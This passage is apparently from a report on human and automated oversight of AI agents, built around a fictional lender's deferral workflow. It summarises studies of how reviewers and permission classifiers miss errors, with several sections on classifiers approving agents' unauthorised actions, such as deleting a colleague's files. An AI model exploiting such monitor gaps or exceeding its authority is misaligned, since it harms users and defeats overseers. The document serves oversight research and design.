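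The lender has to collect some evidence before the old model is retired. Once the provider announces a retirement date, the lender can rerun every disputed case and test the model on pairs of invented applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did to look for religious bias. Running a thousand pairs five times each would take 10,000 requests, or ten days' normal volume. Invented borrowers have no right to erasure, so the lender could keep these test results indefinitely. They would show how the model tended to treat different groups, though not what it did in a particular case.

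A lender that runs a downloadable model can keep the model file. It would also have to preserve the surrounding software and perhaps the hardware, and even then the answers could vary slightly from run to run.

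## Which cases should go to a person, and when?

Good records let the lender explain a wrongful refusal years later, but a person who reviews the case in time can stop the refusal letter from going out. A review point is a place in the workflow where a person must examine a case. Each one takes staff time and can catch only the errors visible at that stage, so the lender has to choose which cases people review and when.

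### Six kinds of review point

Having a person approve the agent's plan before the agent does anything can catch a misunderstood task. In ten of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different version of the task, so nothing the team did afterwards could have answered the real question. Approving plans takes the lender's staff little time. Every deferral follows the same steps, so they can approve the workflow once and then again after each change. But they give approval before the agent opens the borrower's file, so it can't catch a misread payslip.

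A person who approves each action just before it takes effect can stop a letter from going to the wrong address. If the lender required approval only for ledger changes and letters, it would need about 2,000 approvals a day, which would take a little over eight hours at 15 seconds each. Nobody can read a borrower's file in 15 seconds, so the reviewer would mostly catch errors visible in the action itself. Approval would also come too late to undo an earlier step that didn't require it, such as sending the payslips to an outside scanning service.

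Some actions are similar enough to approve as a batch. If a fault makes the lender wrongly charge 40 borrowers a late fee, one employee can approve a list of 40 refunds in a few minutes. A list makes some errors easier to see, such as a refund ten times larger than the others, but it hides an error that looks like the entries around it. Cases also wait while the batch fills, and that wait may be too long for a borrower whose payment is due that evening.

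With escalation, the agent or a rule outside it holds an uncertain case for a person to decide. The cost depends on how many cases the lender chooses to hold. The person decides before the letter goes out, so the decision is late only if the queue is long. However, escalation misses a wrong decision if the agent was confident and no rule flagged the case.

Checking a random sample of cases afterwards reveals mistakes the system made with high confidence and shows how common they are. Checking 50 of 1,000 cases a day takes five hours at six minutes each, and the other 950 borrowers' cases go unchecked. Staff can still correct a ledger entry the next day, but they can't recall a letter that has already been sent.

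The reviewer has to check both the agent's answer and how the agent reached it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a laboratory test in which an agent had to average the movement of a group of fruit flies. The agent used one fly's data for the whole group, and the result happened to fall within the permitted range. The scientists found the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps. A deferral agent could likewise reach the right decision using the wrong borrower's payslip.

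Finally, the borrower can appeal. This can catch errors that nobody at the lender could have seen, because the borrower knows things that aren't in the file. Appeals cost the lender little unless many people make them, but the borrower has to do the work, and a payment may fall due before anyone answers. Appeals are also a poor measure of how often the agent errs, because nobody complains about a deferral they shouldn't have received and few people dispute a small late fee.

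### Choosing the cases

When a person has to see a case depends mostly on how much harm a wrong decision could do and whether it can be reversed. Staff can usually correct a two-month deferral that the agent should have refused. If the agent wrongly refuses a borrower who is already two payments behind, the borrower could lose their home, so a person should see the refusal before the letter goes out.

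Reviewers should choose what to check based on how many people an error would affect. An error in a letter template could reach 1,000 borrowers a day, so spending ten hours checking the template would protect more people than spending them on 100 individual letters.

A request's novelty and the agent's confidence help to pick out individual cases for a person to review. The lender needs both because an agent can be confident about a request unlike any in its tests. A rule in the enforcement point could hold some of these unfamiliar requests for review, such as any from an area with a recent flood.

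A reviewer is also more useful if they know something the agent does not. An employee who reads the same file and applies the same rules may well repeat the agent's mistake, while one who can call the borrower's employer can add new evidence. For many errors, software is the better check. Wang and colleagues estimated that human review could have addressed 33% of the failures they studied but was the most direct remedy for none of them. Like the study's other estimates, this is only a rough guide to lending.

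| Criterion | Case at the lender | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Refusal to a borrower who is two payments behind | Approval before the letter goes out |
| Reversibility | Two-month deferral that meets every rule | Random sample the next day |
| Number affected | New template for refusal letters | Approval before first use |
| Novelty | First requests after a flood | Escalation until staff have updated the policy |
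| Confidence | Two payslips that seem to conflict | Escalation |
| Reviewer's knowledge | Borrower who says a new job starts next month | Escalation to an employee who can call the employer |

These criteria can conflict. A refusal may have severe consequences even when the case is familiar and the agent is highly confident. Such a refusal should still go to a person, because a confident agent can be wrong.

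### How many errors escape?

The simplest way to apply the severity criterion is to have a person check every refusal. A short formula shows how much this would achieve:

escaped errors = N × e × (1 − r × d)

Here N is the number of cases, e is the agent's error rate, r is the share of its errors that reach a reviewer, and d is the share of those that the reviewer detects and corrects.

Suppose the agent gets 20 of 1,000 daily requests wrong (2%), and 14 of those errors are wrongful refusals. If reviewers check every refusal, they see 14 of the 20 errors, so r is 0.7. If they detect half of the errors they see, they catch seven and the other 13 escape.

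At six minutes a case, including a minute to write down the reasons, reviewing all 1,000 requests takes 100 hours, or 12.5 people working eight-hour days. The lender refuses about 200 requests a day, and checking those takes 2.5 people. The table compares this with some alternatives, using assumed detection rates.

| What the lender reviews | r | d | Errors that escape | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
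| Nothing | 0 | – | 20 | 0 |
| A random fifth | 0.2 | 0.5 | 18 | 2.5 |
| Every refusal | 0.7 | 0.5 | 13 | 2.5 |
| Every refusal, 12 minutes each | 0.7 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 5 |
| Everything | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 |

Extending review from refusals to all requests takes ten more people and catches three more errors a day. Doubling the time spent on each refusal takes 2.5 more people and catches about four more errors a day, if the extra time raises detection to 80%. The lender should find out whether the extra time improves detection before it hires enough people to review every request.

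It could also send reviewers the 200 requests on which the agent is least confident. If the agent's confidence separated right from wrong decisions as well as GPT-5.5's did on τ-bench, and followed the same bell curves as before, those 200 requests would contain about 48% of the 20 errors, and 15 errors would go uncaught. The plain rule about refusals works better in this example, but it would work worse if most of the errors were wrongful approvals.

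The formula leaves out mistakes that reviewers introduce. Suppose they wrongly overturn 1% of the correct decisions they see. Reviewing everything would then add almost ten errors a day, about as many as it removed, so the 12.5 reviewers would barely change the total. Reviewing only refusals would add about two errors a day and remove seven.

### Same accuracy, different amounts of review

Two agents with the same error rate can need very different amounts of review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this in *READY or Not*, which tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audits. Some of the researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data for AI. In each audit, an agent searched a patient's record, answered a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence. The READY method accepts answers above a confidence threshold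 and sends the rest to a clinician. The researchers chose each agent's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

They calculate the reliability of agent and reviewers together as

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those, and h is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest.

Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. For 1,000 requests, GPT-5.4 would send 96 more cases to a person. At six minutes per case, that is more than a full working day for one reviewer.

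Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. About 84% of the answers it kept were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5's estimated reliability was 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 86%. That estimate is well above the target because the method adds a safety margin and requires a cautious lower estimate to reach 76%.

The reviewer accuracy of 0.90 in that sum is an assumption, since no clinician reviewed the cases. If reviewers were right only 80% of the time, they would need to check 68.8% of GPT-5.4's cases and 41.6% of Sonnet 5's. With perfect reviewers, the figures would be 27.2% and 25.6%. An agent that is good at flagging its own errors is therefore most useful to an organisation with less accurate reviewers.

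The size of the gap also depends partly on which thresholds are available. An agent that reports only a few confidence values gives the organisation few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five values, and the only threshold that met the requirement sent every case to a clinician. Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked its answers best of the 16 agents, but it needed review of 61.9% of cases because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. MiniMax M3, with the same accuracy and a worse ranking, needed review of 33.9%. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents over a range of targets.

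The lender would want far more than 76% reliability. Under the formula, review at those higher levels helps only where reviewers are right more often than the agent. In the earlier example, the agent is wrong on 14 of 200 refusals, or right 93% of the time. Reviewers who decided those 200 cases afresh and were right 90% of the time would make 20 errors instead of 14.

### How people supervise agents in practice

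Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

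Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to monitoring them. It argues that legally requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The data are consistent with that, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. The study does not measure how many mistakes the interruptions caught, and Anthropic sells the product that such a requirement would slow down.

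A developer can test code before releasing it, but a lender's refusal letter takes effect when the borrower reads it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its API data are irreversible, such as emailing a customer. By comparison, the lender's 1,000 letters are 5% of its 20,000 daily actions. Anthropic's argument is a good reason not to require approval for all 20,000, but it has little bearing on whether a person should see the 200 refusals.

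Claude Code also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of the stops that Anthropic sampled, it offered the user a choice of approaches, and in 11% it requested approval for an action. The lender could similarly let its agent hold a case when a payslip is illegible, but this would not help with payslips the agent misread without noticing.

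*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, conducted in July and August 2025. The developers restricted their agents in advance, planned tasks with them and reviewed the results. They rarely watched the agents run, probably because they had divided the work into small tasks that finished quickly. Instead, some relied on warning signs such as an unusually long run. That fits Anthropic's finding that 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

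The developers found the results hard to review. They had not written the code, so they took longer to understand it, and they felt they had to reread everything each time the agent fixed something. Many took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan, accepting code that passed its tests, skimming the agent's summaries, and trusting the agent on subjects they did not know.

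Relying on tests can be sensible if the tests are good. Reviewers trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is more worrying for the lender, because escalated requests are the unusual ones. A reviewer who has never handled a flood claim might approve whatever the agent suggests. The lender should send such cases to someone who knows the subject, even if that person has a longer queue.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, so the interviews can't show how common these habits are. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect people who understand agents less well to find supervising them even harder, and that would include most loan officers.

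### What a reviewer needs

A review point is useful only if the reviewer can intervene effectively. Passi and Singh argue that this requires people to understand the system, see what it is doing, have control over it and be able to act in time. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to make most of this possible, but only the lender can give its reviewers enough time.

A reviewer given more than they have time to read is in effect uninformed. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading the 7,230-word log at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, five times what the lender allows for a whole case. A reviewer of refusals needs the borrower's documents, the ledger values, the rule the agent applied and any blocked proposals, preferably on one screen.

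Competence declines without practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) compares reviewers to pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot. It recommends that employers require similar practice and that reviewers demonstrate they can override the system. The lender could have each reviewer decide ten requests a week without seeing the agent's answer. At six minutes per request, this would take each reviewer an hour a week, and the results would show how often staff and the agent disagree.

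A reviewer must also be able to refuse approval without being penalised, and an ordinary productivity target can prevent this. At six minutes per case, a reviewer who approves everything finishes 80 cases in eight hours. If a case that needs correcting takes 20 minutes, a reviewer who finds five errors finishes about 68. A manager who looks only at the totals will reward the first reviewer. The lender should count time spent on corrections separately and let reviewers hold a case without a supervisor's permission.

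Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, have it repeat a task or contest its output. For the lender, this means a reviewer who sees the same error in six files should be able to stop all refusals, or reach someone who can, before the agent sends the next hundred.

The lender also needs a rule for days when there are too many cases to review. If a flood raises the number held for review from 200 to 400 a day, the same 2.5 reviewers fall behind by 200 cases a day, and after five working days 1,000 borrowers are waiting. Releasing those cases automatically would remove the review when the requests are least familiar. Holding them is safer, provided the lender suspends late fees and collection calls until someone has decided.

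## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The lender assumed in its staffing estimates that reviewers catch half of the errors in the work they check. In most experiments, people checking automated work catch less than half, and they often feel confident about work in which they missed errors.

### Automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. People miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or they follow the system's advice even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. One of the lender's reviewers might not open a second payslip because the agent flagged no conflict. Another might read the payslip, see that the borrower qualifies, and approve the refusal anyway.

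*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) uses this research to question a popular legal safeguard, the requirement that people oversee government algorithms. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such oversight. Some only restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some leave the final decision to an official's discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Policymakers generally seem to mean that the official can overrule the system, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information.

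Green argues that none of these conditions reliably produces better decisions. US judges can overrule the risk scores used in pretrial release decisions, and they often do so to detain defendants whose scores supported release. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias persisted even after researchers trained people and told them to verify the system's output. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Green concludes that requiring human oversight mostly gives false reassurance, so agencies adopt systems they should have fixed or rejected.

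*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. Their problem was not too much deference, so a high rate of disagreement is poor evidence of good review. A reviewer at the lender who overturns 10% of refusals could be overturning the wrong ones.

Doctors are susceptible too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Few hospitals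 would buy a product that was wrong in 30% of cases, so the figures don't describe ordinary practice. But a more accurate product might give doctors less reason to doubt it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they had been without help.

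Improving the AI can weaken human review. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was higher-quality. If the lender's agent improves, its reviewers may also miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

### One dangerous command among many

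The largest experiment on people approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a separate model called a classifier, instead of the user, allows or blocks risky actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people with the classifier. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

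The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. An employee at the lender who approved a ledger change or letter every 15 seconds would reach 50 requests in less than 13 minutes.

People also added little to what the classifier caught. Testers blocked only six of the commands that it missed, or about 5%, so the missed commands were probably hard for people too. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%.

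In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic suggests that many approve requests by reflex, but a careful user would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do object to larger decisions. They may have rejected some plans because they changed their minds or had different tastes, and the figure doesn't show how many bad plans they accepted.

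The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference could be due to people choosing manual approval for riskier work.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, because agents that stop less often can do more work. The testers were not risking their own code, which may have made them less careful, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The company does not report how often the classifier wrongly blocked commands in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

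A wrongful refusal is also less obvious than a clearly dangerous command, because it looks like any other refusal until someone reads the file. But a loan officer has more time and more relevant training than a tester clicking through prompts. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many errors the lender's reviewers would catch. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to them, because it fits other research on repetitive monitoring. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

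### How good is the classifier?

The classifier's results were weaker in earlier tests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), it reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use those to get an action approved. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

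In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The company wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier on this weakness. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to maintain software systems, each with a clear aim but unclear limits. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 81.0% of those that exceeded its authority went ahead. One reason was that 36.8% of all the actions never reached the classifier, because Claude Code let the agent edit project files without a check. Of the actions that did reach it,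 the classifier let through 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the benchmark on newer versions of Claude Code and two competitors, Codex and Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The three products' checkers approved between 54% and 93% of unauthorised actions. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the checker approved.

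Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests and submitted the same actions again, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of the unauthorised ones. They also blocked fewer authorised actions. Using stronger models without adding the rules did not consistently help.

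| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Actions it should have stopped | Missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions beyond the user's wishes | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Actions on ambiguous requests that reached the classifier | 70% | 32% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | 24 actions on ambiguous requests | 54% | 37% |
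| Yang and colleagues, with the missing rules added | The same 24 actions | 8% | 2% |

The classifier changed between these tests, and its results can also vary between runs. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the 24 actions with the original requests, the classifier missed 16 instead of 13. But differences as large as those in the table probably depend more on the kind of error than on chance or the classifier's version.

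No people took part in the ambiguous tests, so the tests can't show whether a person would have done better. The user who typed the request would at least have known whose files they meant, but a hired reviewer would not have known, just as the classifier didn't. The lender should therefore give both its reviewers and its automated checks the operating policy, instead of expecting them to infer it from a borrower's message.

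### Better displays, same errors

If reviewers miss errors because an agent's record is hard to read, a clearer display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows a running record of its steps.

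In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three participants noticed. Participants found the record long and repetitive.

The researchers then compared three summary designs for finished tasks. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

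For the third study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the supporting evidence. Another 12 people each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer took them an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Accuracy rose only from 73% (35 of 48 judgements) to 77% (37 of 48).

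The published averages imply that this small gain came from participants rejecting two fewer right answers, not from catching more errors, since they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed, since these also appeared beside requirements that the agent only claimed to have met.

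A study with 12 people could easily miss a moderate improvement. Still, the lender should be more confident that a well-designed review screen will save time than that it will help reviewers catch more wrongful refusals. The lender should also avoid showing a green tick beside "income checked" unless something other than the agent checked the income.

### Checking without finding

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) examined more closely where review breaks down. They had 36 people each use a coding agent to do six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a set of automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect that the checks missed in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

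Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the reviewers did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise what it showed.

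One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect by leaving a balance other than zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not have. Similarly, a reviewer at the lender could spend six minutes confirming the loan's age and payment history and miss that the agent had read a fortnightly payslip as a monthly one.

Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference is the time it takes to fix a defect, so it doesn't prove that giving everyone more time would help.

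A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but one of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because only six people were in the second group.

### Where review has helped

Some reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with a language model called AMIE. They found clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified these hallucinations, and the combination of doctor and model led to fewer errors overall. The trial did not directly test the model alone, so it can't show how much the doctors' review improved on the model's answers.

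The cardiologists were checking claims in their own field, and many of the hallucinations were easy to verify, such as a feature the model attributed to a heart scan but the scan report did not mention. Checking for such errors is more like comparing an agent's stated income figure with a payslip than judging whether a borrower's difficulties are temporary.

Green acknowledges an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that screens reports of neglect. The evidence from programming is weaker. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that code written almost entirely by agents introduced security flaws at 3.2 times the rate of code that people and agents wrote together. People may have delegated different kinds of work in each case, so their involvement may not explain the whole gap.

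Whether reviewers catch errors therefore seems to depend on what they know and can check. None of these studies involved loan officers, so the lender has good reason to measure its own reviewers.

### What could make reviewers better?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewers get worse at catching errors over time because "oversight degrades the overseer": people who only approve an agent's work get out of practice at doing it themselves, and they become less attentive during long sessions. If developers then train agents on those approvals, agents could learn to produce confident summaries that tired people accept. The paper cites research on skill loss from several fields but does not test the whole sequence.

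One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a long plan. The evidence for the remedies they propose varies.

Asking for fewer, larger approvals fits the finding that testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated. But Anthropic did not test whether people who received fewer requests would have caught more of the dangerous commands. Larger approvals also contain more to read, and Magentic-UI's users struggled with long records. The lender could reasonably combine the ledger entry and the letter for one refusal into a single approval.

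People clearly engage more with plans than with single commands, but nobody has shown that they catch more errors that way. They may not, since some participants accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable.

Another proposal is for reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's. This addresses the problem in the mammogram experiment, where the suggestion came first. But the reviewer then has to do the whole task, which removes much of the saving from using an agent. The lender could reserve this method for refusals to borrowers who are close to losing their homes.

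Automated first checks have the strongest results, at least for errors that a rule or a model can recognise. Including a preview of an action's effects may improve these checks. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an automated approver that receives a short report of a command's effects from a trial run in a sandbox. It blocked a deployment tool that would also have overwritten source code and a database update that would also have deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode had allowed both because each command was exactly what the user had requested. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds. The lender's software could similarly show how the ledger would look after the change.

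Automated checks leave fewer errors for human reviewers to find. Suppose the lender's agent wrongly refuses 14 borrowers a day and a new check stops 12 of those refusals. The reviewers would then see two errors among nearly 190 refusals, and an individual reviewer might go a whole day without finding one. The remaining errors would also tend to be the difficult ones.

One remedy is to plant known errors among the real cases, which keeps errors from becoming rare and shows who is still catching them. If the lender added ten wrong refusals a day to its reviewers' queue, checking them would take about an hour of staff time in total. If reviewers had caught 100 of the 200 planted errors after 20 working days, the lender could put their detection rate at between 43% and 57%, and use that range instead of an assumed figure to estimate how many errors escape. The planted cases must resemble the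 agent's real mistakes, and the software must never send the refusal letters for them.

Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure attention, but it is less certain that they improve it. In the programming study, participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Because everyone received the feedback, practice could explain some of that rise. Participants also appeared to become less alert after a single correct task, which suggests that one planted error a month would do little.

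Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job. They suggest that a reviewer who misses a test error could take a break, change tasks or retrain. They also recommend regular breaks and rotation for everyone, but don't report a trial of either with people who supervise agents.

Green would require a government agency to publish evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before adopting an algorithm. A private lender could adopt the first requirement by giving its reviewers several hundred stored refusals for which it already knows the right answer, and checking whether they correct more errors than they introduce.

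## Who answers for a wrong decision, and what do they owe?

Some wrongful refusals will get past the lender's reviewers, and the borrower then needs someone to repair the harm. Suppose the agent reads a fortnightly payslip as a monthly one, counts less than half of the borrower's income and refuses the deferral, and a reviewer approves the refusal. The borrower misses two payments, and the lender charges late fees and reports the missed payments to a credit agency.

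Many people helped to cause this refusal. The model's developer trained a model that confuses pay periods, the provider never tested the agent on fortnightly payslips, the lender gave its reviewers six minutes a case, and this reviewer did not look at the dates. Liability is a narrower idea, a legal duty to pay for harm or put it right. It can fall on a company that did nothing careless, as when an employer pays for a clerk's mistake. Accountability means having to explain what happened and make changes in response. The accountable owner may have been on holiday when the letter went out, and may owe the borrower nothing personally, but still has to explain the refusal to the board and the regulator.

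### Who controls what

| Party | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model is trained, when it changes and when it retires | Which documents the lender's agent reads |
| Provider of the agent | Instructions, tools, logging and the means of stopping it | How much time the lender's reviewers have |
| Deployer (the lender) | Whether to use the agent at all, the operating policy, permissions and staffing | The inner workings of the model |
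| Accountable owner | Limits, changes and restarts, within the budget the lender allows | The model, and often the budget |
| Reviewer | One case at a time, for six minutes | The rules and the length of the queue |
| User (the borrower) | What to tell the lender, and whether to appeal | Everything else |

One company can occupy several rows. A bank that builds its own agent, for example, cannot blame the provider for a missing log.

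The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the work of preventing such failures. A companion report on agents assigns duties under each of ten principles. To make an agent interruptible, for example, its developer builds a shutdown mechanism that works outside the agent's reasoning, and the deployer decides how serious a problem has to be before staff use it. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs must also reverse the effects of the agent's actions when necessary. For the lender, that means correcting the ledger as well as halting the agent.

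Tying duties to control is sensible because job titles and contracts vary so much. But the companion report leaves some duties shared. For example, it requires monitoring that runs independently of the agent, but allows the developer, the cloud platform or someone else to provide it. Each could reasonably assume that another was doing so, so the lender has to find out who is responsible before launch. Bengio and colleagues accept that no single actor controls the whole system and describe methods of attributing responsibility as "still nascent". Their division of duties to prevent failures does not settle who pays when one occurs.

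### A register of decision rights

A lender's policy can require human oversight without specifying who is responsible for it. Coney, in *A decision-rights register for AI agents in private capital firms*, reduces the questions that investors and regulators ask about an AI-assisted decision to whether a named person owned it and whether there is a record. A decision-rights register records in advance who may make each kind of decision about the agent.

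The World Economic Forum playbook recommends named owners for five matters: the agent's role, its authority, the risk it poses, supervision of its consequential outputs, and material changes. It says six groups, from engineers to human resources, usually share these responsibilities. The lender's register should be stricter and name one person for each decision, because six departments can each believe that another has approved a change. The lender and the people named below are fictional.

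| Decision | Who decides | If that person is away | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set or change limits in the operating policy | Helen Marsh, head of loan servicing and accountable owner | Nobody; the old limits stay | New policy version, with reasons |
| Accept the risk of release or wider use | Paul Denning, head of operational risk | His deputy | The test results he relied on |
| Change the model, instructions or tools | Helen Marsh | Nobody; the change waits | New version number and test results |
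| Approve an exception for one loan | Irene Castillo, hardship team leader | Duty supervisor | Single-use grant |
| Stop the agent | Any reviewer or duty supervisor | Another person on shift | Time, reason and last case decided |
| Restart the agent | Helen Marsh | Paul Denning | The cause, and a test of the repair |
| Answer to the customer | George Amadi, complaints manager | His deputy | Explanation sent and corrections made |

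Stopping the agent is the only decision that many people are authorized to make. A mistaken stop delays some borrowers while staff take over. If the agent runs around the clock, it makes about 42 more decisions for every hour a reviewer spends looking for someone with authority to stop it. Restarting the agent requires a senior person because by then there is pressure to clear the backlog.

Someone other than Marsh must accept the risk of release, because her department gains most from the agent's speed. But she needs real powers over the agent. If she asks for more reviewers and the board refuses, the register should record the refusal, since the board then shares responsibility for any errors those reviewers would have caught.

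Registers go out of date when people change jobs. The lender can test its register by phoning the duty supervisor at nine on a Saturday evening and asking for a practice stop. The Forum's advice comes from workshops and interviews, so it reflects what practitioners consider sensible. Nobody has yet measured whether firms with such registers harm fewer customers.

A register also binds only the lender's own staff, so the contract has to set out the provider's duties, including notice of model changes, access to logs and help with an investigation.

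### What the courts have decided

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

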